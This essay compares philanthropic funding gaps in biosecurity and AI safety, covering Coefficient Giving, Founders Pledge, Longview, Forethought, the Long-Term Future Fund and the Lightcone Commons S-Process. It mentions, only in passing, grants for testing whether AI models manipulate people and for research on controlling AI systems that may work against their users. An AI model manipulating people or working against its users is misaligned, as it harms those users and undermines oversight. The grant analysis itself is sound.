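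Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is quickly increasing its biosecurity spending. Its grants database listed $191 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness by February 2024. A March 2026 copy of its fund page, held with Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving — Blueprint Biosecurity General Support (2024)*, lists over $260 million across more than 140 grants. If the two totals cover the same programme, it gave about $33 million a year in between. In April 2026 it said it expected to give more than $100 million that year, because it thinks progress in AI and biotechnology is making the danger more urgent.

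If Coefficient Giving meets its target, it alone will have given over $100 million, so the bottom of Founders Pledge's range is out of date. Its share of all philanthropy for catastrophic biosecurity would be at least 80% if the total is $125 million, and at least a third if the total is $300 million.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* covered several of the gaps Ruhl had identified. Its categories included clean air, protective equipment and safeguards on AI and biotechnology. Applicants needed to write only 500 words to start. Coefficient Giving said people with exciting proposals were often too slow to ask for funding, which suggests it has more trouble finding projects than paying for them.

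A smaller donor who funds one of those projects may just save Coefficient Giving the money. If Coefficient Giving already funds every biosecurity project that meets its bar, it may spend the savings on another cause or keep them for a later year. A donor could ask a charity whether it applied to Coefficient Giving and what it heard back.

The timing of grants may leave gaps for other funders. The call closed on 11 May 2026, and Coefficient Giving doesn't promise another in its *Request for Proposals*. People can still send in ideas, but it warns that it will apply a high bar and won't answer everyone. A good project that starts in July could therefore need a faster funder. A team that needs $50,000 to test its idea, or one whose political allies would distrust money from a large foundation, could also need another funder.

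There is also a good case for reducing the field's dependence on one funder, even if every project currently has enough money. MacArthur provided roughly a third of nuclear philanthropy, and its departure caused years of disruption. Coefficient Giving probably provides a larger share of philanthropy for catastrophic biosecurity. If its managers misjudge a technology, few other funders can support it, and charities may be reluctant to criticise the organisation that funds them. This supports building up other donors over several years, but it doesn't show that a particular charity can use another $1 million today.

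Founders Pledge is trying to bring in such donors, but it has its own ties to Coefficient Giving. Founders Pledge (2025) announced a $4 million Open Philanthropy grant for its running costs over two years, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, was one of the guide's two outside reviewers. Snyder-Beattie knows the field better than almost anyone, but a reviewer from outside its main funder would have been a better check on how short of money the field was.

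The Founders Pledge fund has also done little to diversify the field so far. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* lists ten grants worth $1.67 million. The two most directly concerned with biosecurity came to $350,000. One paid for a government placement on the overlap between AI and biosecurity, and the other supported talks between American and Chinese experts on that overlap and on advanced AI. None of the ten grants paid for germicidal light, protective equipment or early warning. The fund still had $7.46 million on 3 December 2025, after strong donations late in the year. It planned to spend most of this over the following quarters, but a donor who wanted a new respirator project to start immediately would have had little reason to choose the fund then.

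Longview, which focuses on AI and nuclear weapons, and Sentinel Bio give donors less guidance on the size of the funding gap. Sentinel Bio was a new philanthropic fund preparing to launch in June 2024, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *International Bio Funders Compact launches in Australia* (2024). It signed the compact, whose members agree to review the research they fund for safety and security risks. These reviews are a useful precaution because badly chosen research can increase the danger, but they don't show how much more money biosecurity needs.

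The OpenAI Foundation is a stronger candidate for a second large funder. Its $17.2 million grant to SecureBio is more than twice the total of three grants to SecureBio that Open Philanthropy lists ($8 million). The grant also creates a conflict of interest, because SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological risks. SecureBio keeps its detection and AI teams separate, with different leaders and budgets, and can spend the grant only on detection. These protections are sensible, but SecureBio as a whole still has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the foundation.

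## Where do advisors see gaps in AI safety?

AI safety work aims to prevent catastrophes caused by people misusing advanced AI or losing control of it. Coefficient Giving is the largest private funder, as in biosecurity. It has increased its AI spending so quickly that a funding gap an advisor found two years ago may no longer exist.

### The four areas in the 2024 guide

In *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Founders Pledge's June 2024 guide for donors, Barnes (2024) argued that companies were racing to build dangerous systems, that governments had too few resources to restrain them, and that philanthropists had to step in. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* lists one recommended organisation for each of Barnes's four areas.

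| Area | Recommended organisation |
|---|---|
| Global resilience | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank |
| Government capacity | Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which advises on regulation |
| Coordination among major actors | Effective Institutions Project, which works with companies, governments and donors |
| Technical safety research | FAR.AI, a research non-profit |

The case for technical research is mostly about incentives. Founders Pledge's *FAR AI* describes safety as a global public good, so companies invest less in it than in more capable models, which earn them money. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Founders Pledge's guide disputed this sort of reasoning. The commenter was unsure that well-informed companies would want to race, since an AI catastrophe would kill developers too, and thought the main problem was that nobody can predict the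 effects of AI.

But a company's owners would keep much of the profit from a risky system and bear only a tiny share of the harm, so they could rationally take more risk than everyone else would accept. Even if ignorance is the main problem, donors still have a reason to pay for research, because knowledge about AI risks is also a public good. The commenter's argument matters more for choosing between research and advocacy for regulation.

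LawAI's work addresses a shortage of expertise in government. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* argues that lawmakers need help to write precise rules that can survive a legal challenge, and judges that LawAI could use "considerable additional funding", partly to hire operations staff who would free up capacity for other work.

AI safety was short of people who could help separate groups coordinate. In *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, Founders Pledge says it knew of no organisation besides the project that was trying to bring large mainstream donors together with those worried about extreme risks. One of the project's workshops drew funders who planned to give hundreds of millions of dollars to AI research and advocacy in 2024. If the project improved even a few of those grants, it could have been worth far more than it cost.

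Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* argues that most donors try to prevent companies from deploying dangerous AI, while few prepare for prevention to fail. Ruhl makes a similar case for preparing for a nuclear war. Preparing for dangerous AI could include developing ways to shut systems down quickly, making plans to contain them, and training officials to resist blackmail or manipulation. Founders Pledge granted $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats.

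Unlike Ruhl, Founders Pledge doesn't support the claim with a count of existing grants. A count would be hard to interpret, because the measures Founders Pledge says would help against AI include pandemic and nuclear preparedness, on which governments already spend billions.

The recommendations to fund FAR.AI, LawAI and the Effective Institutions Project explain what each would do with more money, mostly hiring, but give no amounts. FAR.AI's position has since changed a great deal. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving and several other funders committed the money during 2025, and that FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Founders Pledge may well have been right about FAR.AI in 2024, but its recommendation is weak evidence of what another donation would do now.

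### What Founders Pledge funds now

Seven of the Founders Pledge fund's ten grants in 2025 dealt at least partly with AI, totaling about $990,000 of the $1.68 million granted. Most of the seven supported unofficial diplomacy. For example, CNAS received $250,000 for talks with experts from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These three control much of the manufacturing needed for advanced AI chips but had no standing forum on AI risks. Another $100,000 went to the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI.

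Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million. Three were meant to help regulators test AI models:

- FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 to develop and run tests for the EU AI Office of whether models manipulate people.
- The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard that makes test results comparable across models.

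One of the other two grants was $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions, which Founders Pledge thought were losing political support. The other was $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit, to coordinate about 130 organisations so that they wouldn't each have to work out their own response to every major AI release.

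Government capacity is a more specific gap than it was in the 2024 list. Regulators have legal powers but can't do all the testing themselves. Technical work is mainly testing and controlling models. Coordination covers both rival states and safety groups. Resilience is no longer a separate AI priority, although Founders Pledge sets aside some money for work that would help in several kinds of disaster. Founders Pledge has also added advocacy that can survive a change of government.

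The case for the testing grants is stronger than most of the arguments from 2024 because it is tied to a specific regulator, task and date. The EU AI Office's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and both manipulation grants were meant to produce results before then. The gap was therefore temporary, so a donor who reads about it in December would need to find out what the regulator lacks now.

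The $500,000 grant to FAR.AI was less than 2% of the money FAR.AI had just secured. Founders Pledge doesn't say whether FAR.AI could have paid for the tests from its general budget. If it could, the grant in effect funded whatever FAR.AI would otherwise have cut. But if other funders had restricted their money to long-term research, the grant may have been the only way to run the tests in time.

### Longview's public and private funds

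Longview Philanthropy reports that its public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each. The fund offered donors speed and expertise, since Longview could respond to an urgent request within days and would check a charity's budget and whether someone else was likely to fund it.

The fund's largest item in 2024 was $733,000 of emergency support for six European civil society organisations working on the EU's AI Act. Longview Philanthropy also lists $150,000 each for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In 2025 the fund supported training for government, US-China discussions on AI and arms control, and tests of what AI systems can do. According to Longview, the fund then closed, and its last grant round includes only donations that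 arrived by 30 September 2026.

*Frontier AI Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy's private fund for large donors raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and granted $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of about $617,000 each. In those nine months it raised nearly six times as much as the public fund granted in its first four years. Longview says the private fund can pay for urgent work, start new organisations and expand the best existing ones, which could describe almost any grant. Only people considering a gift of over $100,000 can see the fund's report.

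The totals imply that the fund still had about $8.9 million in September 2025. Donations may have arrived faster than Longview could investigate projects, or Longview may have been saving for grants it had already planned. Either way, a donor who gave that month had reason to ask what Longview would fund after spending the existing balance.

In its AI work in 2025, Longview supported US policy advocacy, which it considered underfunded, and the young fields of digital sentience and hardware-enabled mechanisms. Digital sentience is the study of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and hardware-enabled mechanisms are chip features that could help enforce rules on AI. A commenter on Longview's post endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but was barely positive about its separate fund for digital sentience. The commenter worried that building up the field would attract people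 to short-term questions about AI welfare instead of the long-term future. The fund's manager replied that broad research and recruitment were among the best ways to influence that future. They disagreed about the value of the work, which can't be settled by showing how little money the field receives.

Longview's AI giving has grown a lot since September 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of funders from mid-2026, estimates that Longview directed about $60 million in 2025 and will direct $350 million in 2026. The 2026 estimate is rough. It doubles the increase in a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million to $266 million in about six months and may include causes other than AI. Even half of $350 million would be about three times the 2025 figure.

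### Why Coefficient Giving wants more funders

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving claims that it can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It didn't publish a calculation for this estimate. It argues that AI safety benefits from more money and from independent money, and that Good Ventures won't support some good projects.

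Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That would put AI safety philanthropy at roughly $450 million to $750 million. The comparison suggests that AI safety received little funding for such a serious risk, but it doesn't show what additional funding would achieve.

Funding has also grown since then. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. If each doubling of funding achieved the same amount, nearly tripling it from 2025 to 2026 would make the next dollar achieve about 65% less. The actual fall is probably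 smaller, because more researchers now want to work on AI safety and politicians are more willing to listen.

Coefficient Giving creates some of the new room for funding by encouraging its best grantees to make bigger plans, with larger computing budgets and higher salaries. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which develops ways to control AI systems that may be working against their users. Higher salaries let a charity spend more money, but they improve its research only if they attract or keep better people.

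Coefficient Giving now says that staff time is its main constraint. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct over $30 million in the first year. The field also lacks people to start projects. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that large gaps remain mainly because funders don't receive promising applications for most of the work they want. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries and software to protect AI development from hackers.

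Donors need more than money to fill such a gap. A donor with the contacts to recruit a founder, or the knowledge to assess a project without help, can add much more than one who gives as much but relies on the same few grantmakers for advice.

Advisors see a gap in independent funding. Policy groups are more credible if they don't depend on one foundation, and a European group may benefit from having European donors. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any single source, so another donor's dollar can let them accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match.

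A match doesn't necessarily double the value of a gift, because Good Ventures would have spent its dollar on something else. Suppose its marginal grant produces 1 point per dollar, and a dollar at the policy group produces *v* points. The donor's dollar adds *v*, and the matching dollar adds another *v* but takes 1 point from another project, so the total is 2*v* − 1. If *v* is 1, the match adds nothing. The total is 2 points if *v* is 1.5, and 5 points if *v* is 3. Coefficient Giving's estimate is therefore plausible for an excellent organisation that won't accept more of its money, but not for an average one.

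The Centre for Long-Term Resilience shows how hard it can be to reduce dependence on one donor. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* describes a grant of £4 million over three years, plus up to £3 million to match money from others. If the centre raised £3 million elsewhere and received the full match, Open Philanthropy would still provide £7 million of the £10 million total. The centre would need more than £7 million from others to bring that share below half.

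Other donors can also correct the largest funder's mistakes. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to see that technical safety work had become more valuable. It says it is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, was already supporting some of this work. A large funder can also easily miss opportunities to make small grants to individuals, which the Long-Term Future Fund used to do.

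The field already depends less on one source. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimates imply that Coefficient Giving's share of the listed funding will fall from about 72% in 2025 to about 56% in 2026. These shares are approximate because the estimates count some money twice, such as when one funder gives through another.

**Some gaps are in work that Good Ventures won't fund.** Coefficient Giving cites, as an example, conservative groups that could do influential work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024) makes a similar case, listing political campaigns, which foundations can't support, and many non-American think tanks that don't want to seem under American influence.

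Todd had recently recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances. He guessed that organisations without full access to Good Ventures could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He estimated that these organisations had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as others to get funded in that grant round.

This is the best reason for another donor to give, because Good Ventures is unlikely to pay if they don't. But Todd's list also included groups that Open Philanthropy had judged to be below its funding bar. A donor who supports one of those groups is assuming that the largest funder misjudged it, so it is important to find out whether Open Philanthropy considered a group ineligible or unconvincing. Todd's estimate also predates most of the new money, including donations from people who became rich at AI companies.

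### Forethought's 2025 appeal

Forethought is a research non-profit whose leaders include the philosopher William MacAskill. It studies how to prepare for AI far more capable than people, including how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million and reported that Longview and Coefficient Giving had endorsed Forethought and were recommending it to donors.

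Forethought already had enough to cover its baseline budget until mid-December 2026. It wanted $2.4 million to continue at that level until June 2027. The other $1.5 million would pay for an expansion, raising the 2026 budget from $4.1 million to $5.1 million and the staff from about 13 to 16. Most of the appeal was therefore for spending more than a year away.

The effect of an extra $100,000 would have depended on whether it funded the expansion or only added to the reserve. The expansion cost about $324,000 a year for each extra member of staff, so the gift could have paid for about four months of one person's work. In the reserve, it would have covered nine days of the baseline budget. A larger reserve still has some value, because an organisation can hire good people more easily when it can promise them a job for longer.

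Forethought's page on the funding platform Manifund, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, says it had raised $5.2 million in the previous 12 months. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who distributes grants through Manifund, decided to contribute but didn't consider the gift "critical or deeply counterfactual". He thought it would make Forethought more comfortable with growing quickly.

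Nanda also wrote that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) endorsed Forethought but couldn't give to it directly, for reasons he didn't find important. Coefficient Giving recommends grants, but Good Ventures and other donors can decline them. Longview does control some money through the Frontier AI Fund, but it isn't public whether Forethought is one of that fund's 18 grantees.

Commenters on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* discussed other reasons a well-regarded organisation can stay short of money. One of them, Scott, who sometimes helps choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, asked why Coefficient Giving needed more grantmakers when he could already name five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million. One of its grantmakers replied that an organisation might be looking for other donors, have good uses for the money that still fall below Coefficient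 Giving's funding bar, have expanded its plans since its last grant, or be awaiting review.

A group that needs independent money can benefit from an outside gift even if Coefficient Giving has plenty to spend. If the group's extra work falls below Coefficient Giving's funding bar, the donor needs a reason to value it more highly than Coefficient Giving does. If the group is only waiting for a review, Coefficient Giving might have funded it a few months later anyway, and the gift would mainly get it the money sooner.

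A sceptical donor could therefore ask Forethought whether Good Ventures had turned it down or was never able to fund it, and whether that has changed. The donor could also ask which hire would go ahead only with the extra money. The 2025 figures are too old to show this, because the baseline funding they describe runs out this month. Forethought must have raised more money since then or cut its plans, or it must be close to running out of money.

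The two endorsements are good evidence that informed people value the research, but they count for less than two independent judgements would, because Coefficient Giving has paid much of Longview's operating costs and the organisations work closely together. Forethought's *Donate* also quotes Longview's AI programme officer and a former senior adviser at Open Philanthropy. Neither endorsement comes with a published estimate of how much more money Forethought could use well.

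Serhat, a commenter on Forethought's Manifund page, questioned whether the research justified the money. He pointed to a paper on whether self-improving AI could cause an explosion in AI progress. One of its key estimates ranged from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both values that predict an explosion and values that don't. He asked what independently verifiable results would show that the research was working, and what findings would lead Forethought to abandon a major part of it.

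Forethought's main evidence of its influence is that it advises staff at AI companies and that 80,000 Hours told it its research was a major influence on a new ranking of the world's problems. Its work with companies is more useful evidence, because a donor can ask which safeguards a company adopted and whether the company would have adopted them anyway. The ranking shows only that Forethought persuaded people who already shared many of its concerns.

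## What would an extra donation to an AI safety fund pay for?

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published examples of the grants it would probably make if it raised $100,000, $1 million, $5 million, $7.5 million or $10 million over the following six months. The examples were fictional, but the fund's staff created them by combining real applications.

### Grants at five budget levels

At least one fund manager scored each application from −5 to +5, and the fund paid for it if the average score passed a threshold. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund until it closed, ranked the previous six months' applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring, to see which applications each budget would cover. He and a colleague, Linch Zhang, then picked applications at random from each budget level, and Zhang wrote fictional applications based on them.

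| Money raised over six months | Score needed | Example of a grant the fund could then add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Not stated | $55,000 for a computer scientist to spend a year studying how advanced models fail |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a year's research on how language models work internally |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts about AI into Spanish |
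| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a researcher whose earlier grant had produced little to try a more theoretical subject |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers didn't think would have much impact |

The levels are cumulative. With $1.2 million, the fund would make all the grants in the first two rows and $200,000 of those in the third. It had about $1 million in reserves and pledges at the time, so a new donation would have paid for the better projects in the $5 million row.

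The threshold was then 2.9. It had been 2.5 since November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, and 2.0 before that. The fund said it made the latest increase because donations were unusually low and applications were unusually numerous and good.

By these figures, the fund had room for another $4 million over six months at a bar of 2.5, since it could use $5 million and had $1 million. At a bar of 2.0, it had room for $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy was adding $2 to every dollar donated, so other donors needed to give only about $1.3 million to fill the $4 million gap. The match didn't necessarily triple the value of a donation, though, and neither did Good Ventures' implicit one.

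A donor can't tell from a total of $4 million whether the money would pay for more technical research or more translated blog posts. With the examples, a donor who thinks the translation is worthless can give elsewhere, and one who thinks Spanish-speaking readers are badly neglected can give more. The fund also wanted to stop donors from assuming that their money would pay for its average or best work.

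Zhang described a typical application near the funding bar. A student or recent graduate of a leading university wants 6 to 12 months of support for a project that a well-known mentor likes but the fund's managers find unexciting. Zhang thought the median such application would score a little below 2.5. This description gives donors a much better idea of what an extra donation would pay for than a list of past successes would.

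The scores are less useful for judging how quickly the value of extra money falls. Managers mostly scored applications to decide whether they should pass, and took less care over ones that were clearly good or clearly bad. A project that scored 4 therefore isn't necessarily twice as valuable as one that scored 2. The table ranks the first $1 million above the next $4 million but doesn't show how large the difference is. The $100,000 row is unrealistic, because many managers would probably have quit if the fund had so little to give away.

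The method also assumes that future applications will resemble recent ones in number and quality. The fund considered this assumption conservative because it ignores that a richer fund might attract better applicants. But the pool could also get worse if other funders paid for the best projects. If they had funded the best $1 million of projects, a $5 million budget would have reached as far down the ranking as $6 million did before. The 2023 list could have badly misled a donor who relied on it a few years later, when several other funders were supporting the same kinds of people.

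### Grants near the bar in 2024

The Long-Term Future Fund published a second list in November 2023 and a third in 2024. The third list omits the budget levels and describes nine fictional grants similar to ones the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. They include $105,000 for ten months' work on standards for screening DNA orders, $25,000 for a lawyer to finish a book on international AI governance, and $6,000 for a programmer to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable code. The fund expected new donations to pay for work of similar or slightly lower quality.

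Some of these applicants look much more accomplished than the students Zhang had described. The DNA specialist, for example, had already advised government agencies and major suppliers. The bar for funding may have risen, or the fund may just have written fuller descriptions.

A reader complained that the list didn't show which of the nine had been successful. This probably matters little to a donor, because all nine were close to the bar. The sizes of the grants matter more. The nine cost $566,000 in total, including $175,000 for a three-year PhD and only $6,000 for the weekend project. A donated dollar is about 29 times as likely to go to the PhD as to the weekend project, but the list gives each one entry. A commenter on the 2023 list had suggested choosing the examples in proportion to their cost, which would have fixed this.

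### A fund for AI alone

Two of the nine grants, worth $145,000, were for biosecurity. The examples weren't meant to give exact proportions, but a donor who wanted to support only AI safety could reasonably have worried that some of the money would go to other causes.

The fund's managers had already created an alternative for such donors, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (2023). It opened in the last week of December, before it was fully ready, so that people could donate before the US tax year ended. It supports technical research, policy work and training for people entering the field. Room for more funding is one of its criteria for choosing grants.

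The new AI Risk Mitigation Fund relied on the experience of its parent, the Long-Term Future Fund. The new fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* credits the parent with more than $20 million of AI grants over five years. As of March 2026, the new fund's *Grants* page still listed grants its team had recommended for the older fund, with detailed announcements of the new fund's own grants promised for later. Donors could therefore see what the managers had favored in the past, but could learn little about what an additional gift would pay for.

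Like earmarked gifts, donations to the AI fund might have changed the mix of work less than donors hoped. If the AI fund paid for an AI project that the older Long-Term Future Fund would otherwise have supported, the older fund could spend the money it saved on its next-best application, which might be in biosecurity.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

When the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017, few others made grants for AI safety. By 2026, several funders had large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes. In *Closing the LTFF*, Parikh gives this as part of the background to the closure, along with his view that he and the other managers had more valuable things to do. One of those managers, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where funders choose grants together.

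Parikh was also tired of legal complications. Many of the grants he liked most went to individuals, to for-profit companies or to work close to politics. These created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, so he limited what he would consider. He thought the centre's caution was reasonable but didn't want to keep working within it. A fund's room for more funding can therefore depend on these risks as well as on the quality of its applications, because a project may be good enough to fund and still be too difficult to pay for.

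He chose to close the fund instead of handing its name to a new team, because he thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. The fund had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. Donors who had relied on that record would have had little reason to trust different managers using the same name.

About $3.7 million was left. The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and longtermist projects, which aim to improve the long-run future, and planned to distribute much of it through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so went to the new Transformative AI Fund as a starting grant. Parikh thought one advantage of this plan was that the managers wouldn't have to lower their standards much to spend the balance. This suggests they didn't have $3.7 million of clearly good applications ready to fund at once, although they might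 have found enough with more time.

EA Funds has given the Transformative AI Fund a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and is hiring another grantmaker. Most of the fund's grants will be below $150,000. At that size, the starting grant would pay for only six projects. EA Funds thinks there are enough good opportunities to use several times as much money. It hasn't published a list of marginal grants to support this, but it has promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and asked donors to judge it by those reports.

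The change of scope also affects what a donation can pay for, because the new fund supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. A general biosecurity project, like the doctoral research on the 2024 list, would probably need funding from elsewhere.

### Are evaluators the bottleneck?

Many people in the field expect staff at AI companies to give away billions of dollars. Parikh doesn't think "evaluator hours", the time people spend assessing applications, will be the main obstacle to spending this money well. He would rather make the field better at noticing important ideas that others have missed and acting on them quickly. He thinks full-time grantmakers spend too little time doing research or building organisations to develop that kind of judgement.

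Coefficient Giving, by contrast, considers staff time its main constraint. It expects a new AI grantmaker to direct $30 million a year, so about 33 grantmakers could direct $1 billion a year. But at the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant size of roughly $43,000, spending $1 billion would take more than 23,000 grants. Evaluators' time would therefore severely limit spending billions through small grants, but would be much less of a limit with large ones. Parikh says that small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff.

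The argument for his position is stronger when the sums are large. Suppose a funder has $1 billion that achieves 2 points of benefit per dollar. If better judgement raises this by 5%, to 2.1 points, the gain is 100 million points. Hiring one more grantmaker to spend another $30 million at the old rate gains only 60 million, even if that money would otherwise have sat unused. But nobody knows how to buy a 5% improvement in judgement, whereas hiring a grantmaker is fairly well understood.

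In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes his recent experience helping to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications, which is less than nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent longer than this and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt "starved for time".

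But he also wrote that he would have been happy to see his choices receive "vastly more money" than the round had available. Funders could therefore have spent more in that round without hiring anyone. More hours might have changed which projects ranked highest, but good projects missed out on funding because the round was short of money.

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports on a grants programme, not limited to AI, that funded 42 of 654 applications. The programme turned down some good ideas because it couldn't evaluate them deeply enough and others because it didn't have enough money.

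EA Funds thinks organisations are scarcer still. Fellowships and courses have trained many people, but there is much less support for those who want to start something, and a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project goes ahead. It also says early-stage work needs more funders and many more evaluators. This seems right to the extent that small projects need someone to evaluate them before they can grow into organisations large enough to use a $5 million grant.

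These plans depend on the new money arriving. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could increase intended giving by $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the wealth of existing funders such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also depends heavily on AI. After a crash, the field could have plenty of evaluators but little money for them to grant, and donors whose wealth doesn't depend on AI would matter much more.

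### How Lightcone Commons divides the money

Lightcone Commons uses the S-Process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) used it to combine the views of several evaluators, and Habryka's team has helped to develop the software. According to Lightcone Commons, it works roughly as follows:

1. Each evaluator ranks projects and decides how much money each should get before another project becomes a better use of the next dollar.
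2. Each funder ranks evaluators in the same way. A funder might follow one evaluator's list for the first $500,000 and then start dividing the money between two. Funders can also rank projects directly and ignore the evaluators.
3. The software moves down these lists until the money runs out. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.
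4. Funders look at the result and can change their minds, after which everyone else can respond. Once they all approve their allocations, they have two months to pay. Nobody can veto another funder's grant.

The evaluators therefore estimate the value of money to each project at many levels of funding, rather than a single funding gap. This takes more work, but the software can then recalculate the grants whenever a budget changes.

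In a hypothetical round, Maria has $300,000 and Tom has $100,000. Maria's evaluator would give $200,000 to a research lab and then $150,000 to a think tank. Tom's evaluator would give $120,000 to the same lab, then $100,000 to a training course, and anything left over to a journal.

Both funders want to pay for the lab's first $120,000. Maria's budget is three times as large as Tom's, so she pays $90,000 and he pays $30,000. Maria alone pays for the lab's next $80,000. She then has $130,000 left for the think tank, and Tom has $70,000 for the course.

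If a donor gives Tom another $100,000, Tom's share of the lab's first $120,000 rises to $48,000 and Maria's falls to $72,000. The projects then receive the following amounts.

| Project | Before the donation | After the donation |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Think tank | $130,000 | $148,000 |
| Training course | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| Journal | $0 | $52,000 |

Both evaluators ranked the lab first, but it gets none of the extra money. More than half goes to the journal, and $18,000 goes to a think tank that Tom's evaluator never recommended. A donor who supported Tom because he was enthusiastic about the lab would have misjudged what the gift would fund.

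Tom also has a reason to pretend he doesn't care about the lab. Maria would then pay the full $200,000, and he could give his original $100,000 to the course, $30,000 more than before. This is the "giver's dilemma" that GiveWell described, and splitting the cost only reduces it. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system to some extent but thinks others would notice.

The platform tries to save evaluators' time by letting them ignore applications outside their expertise. They should still expect to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 on each round. They receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3%. It waived both fees for the Long-Term Future Fund because Habryka was involved on both sides. One risk is that an unusual project could fall outside every evaluator's expertise and go unfunded even though no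 one judged it a bad idea.

Urgent projects don't have to wait for a funding round to finish, because a funder can give someone a budget to make grants immediately. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into the budget. In that case, the early grant mostly gets the project its money sooner. If the project gets no money in the round, the early grant may have paid for work that no other participant would have funded.

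Habryka planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round. His tentative list of funders came to about $24.3 million, including $10 million from Tallinn, about $5 million from Moskovitz and about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Tallinn's money was conditional on $10 million from others, who had offered about $14.3 million, so a small extra donation wouldn't have released it. If the others had offered only $9.9 million, another $100,000 could have released Tallinn's full $10 million, a far larger effect than any in Maria and Tom's example.

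By mid-November 2026 Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided and released a report on them. A new donor can learn more from the projects that just missed out than from those that were funded. Habryka asks evaluators to list considerably more projects than they expect to have money for, so the unfunded part of each list is an estimate of room for more funding. Funders can see these lists before they commit any money, but Habryka wants new funders to have a substantial chance of giving at least $50,000 in a round. As with Longview's private AI fund, the best information is mainly available to large donors, and smaller donors have to rely on a pooled fund's managers to use it for them.

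## How did recommendations shift between the three fields after 2022?

Nine months before FTX collapsed, Benjamin Todd already ranked AI safety and biosecurity above nuclear security as uses of a marginal dollar. He was commenting on *Why aren't EA funders funding the NTI?*, a forum discussion about the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security charity. He thought it plausible that a donation to the charity did 1–10% as much good as one to the Long-Term Future Fund, though still more than a donation to about 99% of charities. He was pretty uncertain and hadn't looked into specific nuclear groups. The ranking has changed much less since then than the money available to each field.

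### Open Philanthropy raises its bar

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. FTX's money had disappeared, a fall in Meta's share price had reduced Open Philanthropy's own resources, and more people were doing work it might want to fund.

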